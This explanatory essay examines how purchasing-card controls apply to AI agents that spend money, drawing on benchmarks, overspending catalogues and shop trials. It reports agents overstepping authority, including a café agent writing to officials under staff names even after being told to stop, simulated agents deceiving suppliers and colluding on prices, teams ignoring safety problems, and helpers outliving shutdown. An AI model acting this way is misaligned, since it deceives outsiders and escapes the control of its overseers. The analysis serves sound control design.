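Suppose the workshop misuses 2% of its purchases, and an official who sees requests in advance would stop three-quarters of that. Each approval takes $10 of staff time, and waiting costs an average of $3. The mechanic gives up on one request in 20, and each of those purchases would have been worth $40 more to the workshop than its price, which adds $2 per request. The total cost is $15 per request, so the right threshold for requiring approval is $15 ÷ (0.02 × 0.75) = $1,000.

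### A lower threshold that costs more

The workshop makes 1,000 purchases a year. Of these, 600 are for $100 or less and average $50, 350 are for more than $100 but no more than $1,000 and average $300, and the other 50 average $2,000. After somebody steals a $400 generator, the manager lowers the approval threshold from $1,000 to $100.

| Approval required | Misuse | Checking | Delay and purchases not made | Total cost |
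|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | $4,700 | $0 | $0 | $4,700 |
| Above $1,000 | $3,200 | $500 | $250 | $3,950 |
| Above $100 | $1,625 | $4,000 | $2,000 | $7,625 |
| Always | $1,175 | $10,000 | $5,000 | $16,175 |

The lower threshold reduces misuse by $1,575, or almost half, but adds $5,250 in other costs. This leaves the workshop $3,675 a year worse off, and it would have done better to abolish approvals than to lower the threshold.

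The manager may never notice the extra cost, because it is spread across 350 short delays and conversations, and nobody records the drill that a mechanic decided not to ask for. Misuse does appear in audit reports, where a fall of almost half looks like a success. A manager who answers for thefts but not for delays will tend to set the threshold too low.

Even if checking were free, approval would cost slightly more than it saves on the 350 medium-sized purchases. It prevents an average of $4.50 of misuse per purchase (0.02 × 0.75 × $300), but delay and purchases not made cost $5. Approval would therefore have to be faster as well as cheaper. If each approval required as much work as a purchase order, which GSA says costs $70 more than using a card, the right threshold for requiring approval would be $5,000.

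Lowering the threshold to $100 would save more than it costs if more than about 6.7% of the medium-sized purchases were misuse. The misuse rate could rise if employees learn that nobody checks purchases under $1,000.

Reviewing purchases afterwards, as the Punjab researchers recommend, avoids the delay. Checking a random fifth of the workshop's medium-sized purchases, at $10 per check, would cost $700 a year. Misuse across all medium-sized purchases costs $2,100, so the checks would pay for themselves if they deterred a third of it, even if the workshop never recovered any money.

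## How do AI agents behave when they are given money to spend?

The right approval threshold depends on how often the buyer misspends money, which varies widely among AI models. In a 2026 test of 12 models, five made no payment or budget errors in 80 buying tasks, while the worst made such errors in 28 of them.

### Buying from sellers who cheat

*Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026) gave each model a small budget to buy financial data, such as share prices and company filings. Acting as an agent, the model had to choose sellers, answer a client's question and submit an expense report. The researchers simulated the sellers, but the agents paid with real money, in a digital currency that tracks the US dollar. This setup let the researchers check every payment against the seller's quote, the delivery and the expense report.

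Some sellers quoted more than their listed price, asked for a second payment for data the agent had already bought, or posed as another seller. An agent could catch an inflated quote by checking the listed price, and a repeat charge by checking its purchase history. Dishonest sellers were the main challenge in 26 of the 80 tasks.

| Model | Tasks passed, out of 80 | Dishonest-seller tasks passed, out of 26 | Tasks with a payment or budget error | Average cost per task |
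|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 79 | 25 | 0 | $0.28 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 79 | 26 | 0 | $1.15 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 25 | 0 | $1.43 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 78 | 26 | 0 | $0.26 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 78 | 25 | 0 | $0.76 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 72 | 20 | 4 | $1.97 |
| Beam 1.0 | 61 | 16 | 10 | $0.13 |
| GLM 5.3 | 60 | 12 | 19 | $0.31 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 58 | 7 | 12 | $0.44 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 56 | 12 | 20 | $0.31 |
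| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49 | 9 | 28 | $0.28 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 36 | 2 | 26 | $0.07 |

Across all 12 models, agents paid again in 52 of the 108 cases where a seller asked for a repeat payment, and accepted 60 of 343 quotes above the listed price. Behavior varied sharply between models, even those from the same company. Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine repeat charges it met, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid all nine. A firm that uses one model for all its buying would have the same weakness in every purchase, and a seller who discovered it could exploit it repeatedly.

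Careful buying didn't have to be expensive, since Gemini 4 Argon passed as many tasks as Claude Fable 5.2 at a fifth of the cost. But most of the cost went to running the model rather than buying the data, which could be worth only a few cents. Spending $1.43 to decide how to buy a $180 drill would be reasonable, but it makes little sense for a two-cent data file.

### Paying twice for one filing

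In one task with a data budget of $0.024, the client wanted a valuation of three companies and the profit on three bets. Opus and Sonnet each made 12 purchases at $0.001. A seller, hoagoa-hub, then asked both agents to pay again for a company filing they had already bought. Opus refused and bought the same filing elsewhere, so the agents presumably still lacked a usable copy.

| | Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
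|---|---|---|
| First 12 purchases | $0.012 | $0.012 |
| Next payment | $0.010 to another seller | $0.001 to hoagoa-hub |
| Total | $0.022 | $0.013 |
| Result | Passed | Failed for paying twice |

Sonnet failed, although paying again cost the client $0.009 less. A firm might still want its agents to refuse repeat charges, since a seller who gets paid twice has a reason to try again. The purchase records don't show whether Sonnet overlooked its earlier payment or paid again because that was cheaper. A reminder to check past purchases would help only if it had overlooked the payment.

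The benchmark's best-known figures put waste at between $21.0 and $70.8 of every $100 spent, but they include more than money lost to dishonest sellers. The whole cost of a failed buying task counts as waste, including the cost of running the model, so at Sonnet's average cost, a duplicate payment of a tenth of a cent adds about 44 cents of waste. The figures also include a separate set of research questions, where an answer that earns 80% of the marks counts as 20% waste. Those questions account for $19.60 of Claude Fable 5.2's $21.0, so very little of that amount was lost to dishonest sellers.

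Each model attempted each task only once, so small differences in the ranking may be luck. Even a model with no payment errors in 80 tasks could have a true error rate of almost 4%. But the tasks contained far more traps than ordinary purchasing does. GPT-6 Astra met 127 of them in its 80 tasks and fell for none. An agent that pays a tenth of a cent without checking might also check a $1,000 invoice more carefully. BlockRun, the company behind the benchmark, sells access to AI models, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. Nobody gave the same tasks to people, who also miss false charges.

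### Bills that grow while nobody is watching

An AI agent can also overspend without making a purchase. AI companies usually charge for their models by the token, a piece of text a few characters long, so every step the agent takes costs money. If a step that costs 5 cents keeps failing and the software retries it every ten seconds, the charges come to $18 an hour, or $288 if nobody stops it between 5 p.m. and 9 a.m.

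*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed spending overruns from 2023 to 2026. Khan searched the public issue trackers of 21 open-source projects for words such as "budget", "runaway" and "infinite loop", and kept reports that described a loss or explained what had gone wrong. The most serious overrun cost one user about $2,150. Another user spent $235 in four days on Claude Code, a programming agent.

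Repeated attempts were the most common cause, accounting for 27 of the 110 entries in the full catalogue. The catalogue includes the 63 overruns, along with feature requests and developers' admissions of missing safeguards. In another 22 entries, the software didn't properly show users what they were spending. Thirteen involved agents that had to reread more and more text at each step, and 12 involved software with no usable spending cap. These counts are rough because two people who sorted the entries by cause agreed only moderately (0.44 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

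Eleven entries involved several agents sharing one budget. Suppose three agents each check a shared balance of $10, see enough for a $6 job, and start work at the same moment. Together they spend $18. When Khan reproduced this fault, the agents overspent in all 30 runs. They never overspent when the software made them update the balance one at a time.

The catalogue can't show how often agents overspend. Khan chose projects partly because their users had reported overruns, and nobody counted the runs that stayed within budget. A second search found possible cases in 12 of 20 popular projects, but that is a share of projects, not of runs. Khan also found no case where anyone had prevented an overrun before a user paid, which is unsurprising because users whose caps worked had no overrun to report.

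### Does it help to tell an agent its budget?

A firm could simply write the budget into the agent's instructions. *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (Nabi, Ul Alam and colleagues, 2026) tested this on AI agents that repair faulty computer programs. In the main experiment, agents worked on each of 136 programs four times under each of five conditions. The budget was 1,532 tokens, enough for about two attempts at a repair. In some conditions, software enforced the budget by stopping the agent.

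| What the instructions said | Did software enforce the budget? | Successful repairs | Average tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about a budget | No | 73.5% | 10,088 |
| The size of the budget | No | 76.5% | 9,281 |
| Nothing about a budget | Yes | 53.5% | 630 |
| An irrelevant sentence | Yes | 60.7% | 602 |
| The size of the budget | Yes | 57.9% | 609 |

Agents that were told the budget but not forced to keep to it used six times as many tokens as it allowed. They used only 8% fewer than agents that weren't told the budget, while staying within it would have required 85% fewer.

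The irrelevant sentence, which said only that the task was one of a batch of automated evaluations, was a placebo. Success rose from 53.5% to 57.9% when the researchers announced an enforced budget, but it rose even more with the placebo. Without that comparison, they might have credited the announcement for the increase. Success was 2.8 percentage points lower with the announcement than with the placebo, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 6.2 to a gain of 0.7. Under a tighter budget of about one attempt, the loss was 4.2 points. Reminding the agent of its remaining budget at every step didn't help either.

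The placebo may not have been completely neutral, since telling a model that it is being evaluated might increase its effort. Even so, announcing the budget worked no better than a sentence with no useful information about spending.

Enforcement had a much larger effect. For every 100 programs, the silent cap saved about 946,000 tokens but left 20 more programs broken. The uncapped agents therefore used about 47,000 extra tokens for each additional repair, so the cap saved money overall only if a working program is worth less than those tokens cost.

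These results may not apply to an agent that buys office supplies. The researchers used two fairly small open models and short programs, and an agent with enough tokens for two attempts has little to plan. Models are also poor at predicting their token use, but they can add up prices. In Chen and colleagues' benchmark, the client stated a budget in dollars and sellers quoted prices. Agents passed 304 of the 324 tasks that were mainly about staying within the budget.

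### What do AI agents buy when they run a shop?

Running a shop gives an AI agent far more freedom than a test with a correct answer. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a small shop in the company's San Francisco office, run by a version of its AI model, Claude. At first the shop lost money, partly because staff talked the agent into selling tungsten cubes at a loss. Newer models and better tools largely ended the loss-making weeks. Anthropic also made the agent check prices and delivery times before answering customers, which it considers one of the most effective changes. However, a person checked the agent's purchases because it could not pay for anything itself, so the trial can't show what it would have bought alone.

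Anthropic also appointed an AI manager to approve the shopkeeper's financial decisions. The manager refused more than 100 requests to treat customers leniently but granted about eight times as many. Discounts fell by about 80%, while refunds tripled. The manager and the shopkeeper used the same model and had many of the same blind spots, so the manager wasn't a very independent approving official.

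The Wall Street Journal's reporters later tested a similar set-up in their newsroom. An agent with $1,000 bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, according to Futurism. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), the reporters had set out to manipulate the agent and got it to give away its whole stock. The episode is therefore better evidence of how the agent handled pressure from customers than of its everyday judgment.

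Andon Labs, which built the office shop with Anthropic, has since put AI agents in charge of real businesses. In April 2026 it opened a café in Stockholm run by an agent called Mona, which uses Google's Gemini and had a budget of $21,000. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Mona ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of staff, 6,000 napkins and four first-aid kits. Mona also ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove, according to Andon Labs' account, quoted in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026). An Andon Labs employee suspected that Mona forgot old orders once they fell outside its context window, the amount of text a model can consider at once.

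By mid-May the café had spent more than $16,000 and sold $5,700 of food and drink. Landymore blames needless supplies such as gloves and napkins, but these are cheap, and Andon Labs hoped the early losses came from set-up costs. Six months later, the café's bigger problem appeared to be a lack of customers. On most days it made fewer than ten sales, and on many of those days running the model cost at least as much as the café took in, according to *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026).

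Andon Labs' shop in San Francisco has had similar trouble. The company gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and a three-year lease, and Luna placed large unnecessary orders, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. One was for too many candles, according to the headline of Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026). Schäfer reported in *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco* that the shop was still losing money in September. New shops run by people often lose money too, and Andon Labs had no similar shop with a human manager to compare it with.

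Simulations make it easier to compare models. In Andon Labs' Vending-Bench 2, each model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine business for a year. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) ranks GPT-6 Astra first, with an average final balance of $15,515, followed by GPT-6 Sol with $14,428. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*.

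### When does an agent go beyond its authority?

Some agents understood the task but did things that nobody had authorised. After an employee reported shoplifting, Anthropic's AI shopkeeper offered them a job as a security officer at $10 an hour. It had no authority to hire anyone, and the pay was well below California's minimum wage. The shopkeeper and its AI manager were also ready to fix a price for 400 pounds of onions months in advance, until a colleague pointed out that a 1958 law bans such contracts.

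PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that Mona, the café's AI agent, wrote to Stockholm's alcohol licensing department under employees' names because it reasoned that officials would reply faster to a person. Andon Labs told it to stop, but it wrote again under another colleague's name. Employers can't assume that correcting an agent once will be enough, as they might with an employee.

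In the September simulations, all three new models deceived their suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5 invented price histories and misrepresented terms it had agreed to, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 adopted a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that in an earlier round, competing agents tried to agree on prices, and GPT-5.6 Sol then undercut the minimum it had proposed. A model's score is the money it has left at the end of the year, so successful deception raises its score. A real firm whose agent behaved this way could lose suppliers or face a lawsuit.

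### Are these the same failures as cardholders'?

Most of the AI agents' failures resemble something auditors have already found among people who hold purchasing cards.

| Failure | AI agents | Cardholders |
|---|---|---|
| Error | Ordering 3,000 gloves for a small café | Splitting an order without realising it |
| Deception by a seller | Paying twice for a company filing | Missing a tyre subcontractor's 91 improper charges |
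| Pursuing the task beyond the authority given | Writing to officials under employees' names | Knowingly splitting an order to get supplies sooner |
| Personal gain | None in these cases | Writing $642,000 of cheques to a boyfriend |

The categories can overlap. An agent that pays a repeat charge has both fallen for a seller's trick and failed to check its own records. In the newsroom trial, customers rather than sellers deceived the agent.

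Auditors concluded that cardholders who split purchases mostly wanted to get what they needed for work, and agents that exceeded their authority seem to have done so for much the same reason. Mona used false names to speed up a licence application, and the job offer was an attempt to stop theft. An employee may know that a shortcut is forbidden and weigh the risk of getting caught. It is much less clear whether an agent does this, especially when its instructions never mentioned the rule.

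None of the agents in these cases acted for personal gain, the motive in the worst card frauds. The closest example is from Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), a trial in which AI agents traded goods for the company's staff. One agent bought 19 ping-pong balls as a gift to itself, but its user had allowed it to spend up to $5 on something it wanted.

A cardholder who steals from her employer leaves a loss that an auditor can find. In the simulations, the agents instead cheated outsiders to benefit the business they were running. When an agent keeps goods without paying for them, the business's accounts look better, at least until the supplier complains.

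## Which card controls still work when the spender is an AI agent?

Spending limits work on an AI agent much as they do on an employee, because the bank declines a charge over the limit whoever makes it. Penalties do not deter an AI agent, which has no job or money to lose. Most other card controls still have some value, depending on how the firm applies them.

### The cards on offer

In 2026, payment firms began offering AI agents virtual company cards with familiar restrictions. Stripe lets a company cap each purchase or the total for a period, allow only certain kinds of seller, and make a card work only once. If the company sets no limit, Stripe applies its default of $500 a day.

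The products differ in who creates the card. A person has to create each Mercury card, and the AI agent cannot raise its own limit, according to PYMNTS. Mercury's help page says the agent can retrieve the card number and security code by itself but can never create another card. Ramp's *Virtual cards for AI agents* says the agent requests a card when it needs one, and each card is for one agent and one transaction. *Corpay launches Agent Card for AI business payments* (Bacudo, 2026) reports that Corpay also lets approved AI agents create cards, subject to the controls a firm already uses for virtual cards.

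A limit on each card does not cap total spending if an agent can create more cards. If every card has a $500 limit and the agent creates ten, it can spend $5,000 unless the firm also limits its total spending.

### What does each control assume?

| Control | What it assumes about the spender | Does it work on an AI agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulative limit | Nothing | Yes, if the system checks it at payment |
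| Seller or category list | Nothing | Yes, with the same gaps as for people |
| Expiry date | Nothing | Yes, but the job may end before the card does |
| Single-purchase limit | Splitting a purchase takes effort | Poorly on its own |
| Human approval | The spender makes few enough requests to read | Only for a small share of purchases |
| Daily allowance | The spender wants to keep what is left | No |
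| Penalties | The spender has something to lose | No, though they may influence the person in charge |
| Tips | Other people can see what the spender does | Less well than for employees |
| Segregation of duties | Two spenders rarely make the same mistake or agree to cheat | It depends on how the firm divides the work |
| Three-way match | The documents come from different sources | Yes, and more cheaply than for people |

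### Limits that ignore motive

A cumulative limit stops a charge whether the buyer is dishonest, careless or confused. *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) tested a similar limit on AI agents that handled customer refunds. The agents had authority to refund up to $500 and were supposed to pass on a customer's request for more. In a set-up with no enforced limit, a refund went through in 54 of 60 trials. In 60 trials with an enforced $500 cap, no refund above $500 went through.

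The researchers describe only one attempt to exceed the cap. But in nine of those 60 trials, the agent paid a partial refund that the customer had not asked for. The software allowed these refunds because each was within the cap. Card limits and seller lists have the same weakness, as the earlier barbecue example shows.

The limit must also be stored where the AI agent cannot change it. An ordinary card already works this way, because the bank holds the limit. *AESP* (Wang, 2026) proposes keeping both the limits and the running totals in storage that the agent cannot write to. The paper presents a design and a test plan but no test results.

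Expiry dates need more care. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that an agent's permission can remain valid after its task is complete. If the workshop gives an AI agent a card for 30 days to buy shelving and the shelves arrive on day four, the card stays open for another 26 days with no legitimate use. Cancelling the card when the order is complete would prevent this.

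### The limit that changed during a negotiation

A company can lower a spending limit while an AI agent is still working under the old one. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, give an invented example in which a company authorises an AI agent to spend up to $20,000 on server hardware. The agent negotiates with a seller's AI agent for several days. Partway through, a manager realises that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it in the company's permissions system. But the buying agent checked its authority only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit.

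The bank declines a card payment that exceeds the limit in force when the charge arrives. By then, the agent may have already committed the company to the deal, so the software needs to check the current limit before the agent accepts an offer and again when it pays.

Telling an agent to remember its spending limit is not enough. In *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026), AI agents inherited notes containing a rule that a newer record had replaced, and they could look up only a limited number of records before deciding. In a purchasing version of the test, they followed the outdated note in 112 of 150 trials. When the researchers redirected the lookups so that agents saw the newer record, 145 of 150 decisions in the main test followed it. The agents mostly failed because they used their lookups on other records, and an automatic check at payment avoids this problem.

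Even that check can use old information, because Stripe's running totals may lag by up to 30 seconds. If an AI agent with a $1,000 monthly limit placed a $90 order every second, as many as 30 orders, worth $2,700, could go through before the total caught up. A firm that lets its agents buy this quickly should keep its own running total and check it before approving each charge.

### Splitting a purchase costs software nothing

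To get around a $500 single-purchase limit, a cardholder who splits a $900 shelving order has to go through the checkout twice. An AI agent can place each extra order in a moment, so it could buy $9,000 of shelving in 18 orders within a few minutes.

Some AI agents will make purchases so small that a limit on each one hardly matters. Mastercard expects payments between machines to involve "very high volumes, very small values". An agent that makes 100,000 payments of five cents spends $5,000 without coming near a $500 limit on each payment. *SoK* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) identifies the same weakness in payments between AI agents, where a series of valid payments can add up to more than the user intended.

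An AI agent may also split an order without trying to avoid a limit. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) explains that ordinary software repeats a failed request in the same form, so the receiving system can recognise the duplicate. An AI agent that gets no reply may instead split the request or use a different tool. Suppose the workshop's agent orders 50 pairs of gloves and the confirmation never arrives, so it places two more orders of 25 pairs each. A search for duplicates finds no match, and the workshop receives 100 pairs.

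The single-purchase limit can still catch one large mistake, such as the order for 500 pairs of gloves described earlier. Adding a limit on the number of purchases restores some control over the total. For example, a limit of five purchases a day, each up to $500, caps daily spending at $2,500.

### Human approval under volume

An approving official can check only a limited number of purchases a day. If a firm has 20 AI agents that each make 50 purchases a day, and checking a purchase properly takes two minutes, each day's purchases would take more than 33 hours to check. An official who tried to finish in seven hours would have about 25 seconds for each purchase.

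Reid and colleagues expect reviewers in this position to trust the software too readily and to approve requests by reflex. Asking for approval too often can also lead people to grant broad permissions they never revisit, according to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*. For example, an official who clicks "always allow this seller" to shorten the queue replaces approval of each purchase from that seller with an entry on a list of allowed sellers.

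The usual remedy is to send a person only the purchases that matter most. If 2% of the 1,000 daily purchases are above the approval threshold, the official has 20 to read, which takes 40 minutes. Reid and colleagues also suggest planting known errors in the queue to measure how many the reviewer catches. An official who approves six out of 20 bad requests is stopping 70% of that kind of misuse. The firm can use this figure instead of a guess in the earlier formula for setting an approval threshold.

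Approvals can also go out of date. Suppose an AI agent requests approval for a $600 order, and another agent spends the rest of the budget during the hour an official takes to approve it. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (2026) recommends checking the budget again when the approval arrives, unless the system set the money aside when the first agent made its request.

The order can also change after it is approved. In *Provable Authority*, Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026) propose tying each approval to the exact payee, amount and other terms, so that any change requires a new approval. Their company sells such a system. The problem is older than AI agents. They note that the payment details two managers approve on a screen can differ from those in the file the firm then sends to the bank.

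### Allowances, penalties and tips

An AI agent has no use for money left over from a daily allowance, and other incentives to economise may not work either. Ramp Labs' *Coding agents ignore their own budgets* describes tests in which AI agents that repair software each had a budget of 50,000 tokens per task and saw a running count of what they had used. Agents built on several different models never mentioned the budget in more than 14,000 messages. Their behaviour did not change when the researchers told them that spending more would lower their scores.

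Ramp sells spending controls, so it has a commercial interest in this result, and newer models have since replaced the ones it tested. But Nabi and colleagues also found that announcing a budget without enforcing it had little effect.

Instead of using penalties, a firm can test the agent on hundreds of fake purchases before giving it any money, which it could never do with employees. Chen and colleagues recommend using each model's performance in such tests to decide how much authority to give it. The firm would have to repeat the tests whenever it changed the model.

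Tips, the most common way that frauds were discovered in ACFE's survey, would probably be rarer too, because an AI agent has no colleague at the next desk to notice a new car or an odd phone call. People outside the firm would still see some of its mistakes. A supplier can complain that it hasn't been paid, and whoever unpacks a delivery may question why a small café ordered 3,000 gloves. But if an agent wastes money on data or software, there may be no delivery for anyone to check.

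### If AI agents do not steal, what can card fraud teach?

One could object that purchasing cards are a poor model because their controls exist to stop theft. An AI agent has no personal use for what it buys, and none of the failures described in the previous section involved an agent stealing for itself.

The objection holds for controls that depend on greed or fear, but many of the failures auditors found were by people trying to do their jobs. Most violations in the Army's 2012 audit were split purchases or payments by staff trying to get what they needed or wanted for work, and none of the improper purchases that GAO could explain in 2017 was for personal use. An AI agent told to get hand sanitiser quickly could easily split the order for the same reason the Army's cardholder did.

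The same gaps in a control can let a person or an AI agent overspend, even when no one is dishonest. Blackburn and colleagues describe a finance director who pays under an authority that the company has since changed, and two requests that each clear a spending limit because both are checked against the same balance.

People can also steal through an AI agent. An office manager can tell it to order a barbecue "for the staff event" and then take the barbecue home, leaving a record that looks as if the agent chose the purchase. A dishonest seller can send the agent the same inflated bill it would have sent a clerk. The firm therefore still needs someone other than the requester to confirm that the goods arrived.

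A firm can't use card audits to predict how often its AI agents will break the rules. GAO judged 2% of federal employees' purchases improper, but the rate for AI agents could be much higher or lower depending on the model the firm uses.

### Can one AI agent check another?

Segregation of duties works on employees partly because a dishonest employee needs an accomplice. If the duties are split between two copies of the same AI model, the control can fail without collusion because both copies may make the same mistake.

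Suppose a buying agent accepts 100 false invoices out of 1,000, and a second agent checks each one it accepts. If the second agent also misses 10% and its mistakes are unrelated to the first's, 10 false invoices get through. If it repeats half of the first agent's mistakes, 50 get through. If it repeats them all, all 100 get through and the firm has paid for a useless check. This last case is realistic for some errors. In Chen and colleagues' benchmark, Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid every repeat charge, so a second copy might approve them all too.

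Using a different model helps, but perhaps less than one would hope. Reid and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 AI models in which, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. This suggests that agreement between two models is weaker evidence than agreement between two people who worked separately. A firm cannot use the 60% figure directly in the invoice calculation, however, because it doesn't measure how often the second model is wrong when the first one is.

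Ramp Labs tested whether separating the spender from the approver helps. When its coding agents ran out of tokens, they decided for themselves whether to continue. They approved their own extra spending 97% of the time when the instructions made approval the default, and 79% of the time when the instructions presented the choices neutrally.

The researchers then gave the decision to a separate AI agent, which saw a summary of the work but not the coder's opinion of it. They used 100 tasks, half of which would succeed with more money, so approving everything would be right 50% of the time.

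| What the approver saw | Correct decisions, across six models |
|---|---|
| A summary of the work | 49–67% |
| The summary and good advice from "a colleague" | 64–100% |
| The summary and bad advice from "a colleague" | 6–52% |
| The summary and the true chance of success | 100% |

Using a separate approver did little by itself, since most of the six models performed close to chance. The approver that used the same model as the coder scored lowest, at 49%, but the gap between it and several others is small enough to be luck. The approvers could calculate correctly when they had reliable numbers, but many accepted whatever a colleague told them. An AI approver therefore needs evidence written by someone other than the buyer, such as the seller's quote.

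Separating permissions between agents can fail in a similar way. The workshop might let one AI agent order goods and only another add new suppliers. But Reid and colleagues warn that an agent without permission for a task can ask one that has it, and the second may treat the request as a valid instruction. If the ordering agent is deceived by a fake company, it can ask the other agent to add that company to the supplier list. The second agent should check whether a person with the right authority wanted the change.

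### When nobody thinks it is their job

Dividing a job among several AI agents can also mean that none of them checks the result. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams on tasks where safety conflicted with cost. In one task, the agents had to build a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. It could not meet both targets, so the agents had to choose how much safety to give up.

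Each team had a manager and eight programmers, all using the same model. The researchers tested five Claude models and ran each arrangement about 30 times. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for programs built by teams than for programs built by a single agent. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about five for Opus 4.1 and one for Sonnet 4.6. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, three points, in a second task that involved recommending news articles while avoiding misinformation. A firm therefore cannot predict how well a team will behave from how capable its model is.

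The teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, and so less likely to discover that it missed patients. When they found a problem, they more often ignored it, explained it away or left it to somebody else. Across the five models, these behaviours accounted statistically for 84% of the sepsis gap. The evidence is not conclusive, because an AI model classified the behaviour from the agents' records and already knew how each run had ended. In the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

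Having the agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the researchers told the reviewers to look for safety problems, and neither did a group chat. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a document setting out the safety requirements and to make one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole program, with authority to change anyone's work. In the sepsis task, this brought all the teams back to the level of a single agent. In the news task, it worked for four of the five models and closed about half of the gap for the other.

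The researchers tested only Claude models, and on a different task from buying supplies. Still, a purchasing team could fail in the same way if one agent orders the gloves, another records the delivery and a third pays, but none checks why the workshop needs 500 pairs. People fail this way too, as Navy officials did with the follow-up reviews of pandemic purchases.

The agent in charge of safety helped even though it used the same model as the rest of its team. A copy of the same model can therefore be a useful checker when the other agents would have noticed a problem but not acted on it. It will not help with a mistake that the model makes every time.

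### The case for bringing back the three-way match

Software could also make the three-way match affordable again on small purchases. If 2% of purchases are misuse that loses the whole price, and matching stops half of them, it saves an average of 1% of the purchase price. A $10 check is then worthwhile only on purchases above $1,000.

An AI agent could do the comparison for much less. The cheapest model without a payment error in Chen and colleagues' benchmark cost an average of 26 cents a task, so matching would be worthwhile on purchases above $26. Somebody still has to count the gloves. If that takes two minutes of a storekeeper's time, at $30 an hour, the total cost of the check rises to $1.26, and it would be worthwhile on purchases above $126, such as the workshop's $180 drill.

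The match works only if the documents come from different sources. If one AI agent writes the order, records the delivery and submits the payment, all three will agree even when they are wrong. *TrustBound* (2026) describes a payment system that takes the price from the seller's signed checkout and ignores any other figure it receives. If an agent submits a $200 checkout with a separate note giving the price as $1, the system rejects the payment.

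Stripe lets a firm attach an order number and the expected seller to each card it gives an AI agent. The firm can compare these with the charge before approving it, and software can later compare the amount the seller collected with the amount approved. These checks would catch a charge from the wrong seller or for the wrong amount, but they would catch a wrong item only if the seller sent an itemised receipt.

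Missing paperwork should also become less of a problem. Mercury can automatically freeze a card when a receipt is missing, according to FinTech Global's *Mercury puts AI agents on the company spending line*. For an AI agent, unlike a travelling employee, a freeze only means a delay. The agent can also record every price it compared and every seller it rejected, which no office manager would do for a purchase as small as a drill. This log is a more trustworthy record of what the agent did than of why, because an agent's written reasoning does not always match how it reached a decision, as Reid and colleagues caution. They add that a reviewer may have to piece together records from several agents.

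Sellers' figures for automated checking need some scepticism. PYMNTS reports Ramp's claim that its software screens every transaction with 99% accuracy. If 1% of purchases break the rules, software that approved everything would also be 99% accurate. Ramp also reports that purchases outside company policy fell by 62% over two years at firms using its AI agents for expenses, but the article does not compare these firms with similar ones that did not use the agents.

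### How much could a firm lose?

Let *N* be the number of AI agents, *L* the most each can spend in a period, and *T* the number of periods before anyone notices a problem. The most the firm can lose is

*N* × *L* × *T*

If the firm also sets a shared ceiling *C* on what all the agents together can spend in a period, and *C* is less than *N* × *L*, the most it can lose is

*C* × *T*

Suppose a firm gives each of its 20 AI agents a limit of $4,000 a month. Together they normally spend about $12,000 a month, so the firm also sets a shared ceiling of $15,000.

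| Months until detection | Without a shared ceiling | With a shared ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $80,000 | $15,000 |
| 3 | $240,000 | $45,000 |
| 14 | $1,120,000 | $210,000 |

Employers in ACFE's survey took a median of fourteen months to discover a billing scheme. Software that reads every purchase should find many problems sooner. If a firm replaced its monthly spending limit with a daily limit of $750 and caught a problem the same evening, it could lose at most $750.

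For employees, the losses in the first column are very unlikely, because 20 people seldom all go wrong at once. Suppose each has a 1% chance of wasting the full $4,000 in a given month, independently of the others. The average loss is $800 a month, and the chance of losing the whole $80,000 is practically zero. If the 20 buyers are copies of one model that all fall for the same tricks, the average loss is still $800, but there is a 1% chance of losing the whole $80,000 in a month. The shared ceiling would cut the copies' average loss to $150 but make almost no difference for the employees, who would very rarely reach it.

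A firm may also find it hard to know how many agents it has running. Some AI agents can start others to help with a task, and Reid and colleagues warn that these helpers may keep running after the firm shuts down the agent that started them. If each new agent has its own limit, each one adds to the possible loss unless a shared ceiling caps their total spending.

To enforce a shared ceiling, the system has to check the balance and reserve the money in a single step. Otherwise several agents can spend the same balance at once, as they did in Khan's tests.

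Reservations can tie up money that nobody ends up using. In an example from *TrustBound*, an AI agent reserves $300 of a $500 travel budget before starting work. If the firm then withdraws the agent's permission, the $300 stays reserved, because the agent may already have spent it or have a payment in progress. This is safe, but it leaves only $200 for the rest of the trip until someone checks what happened.

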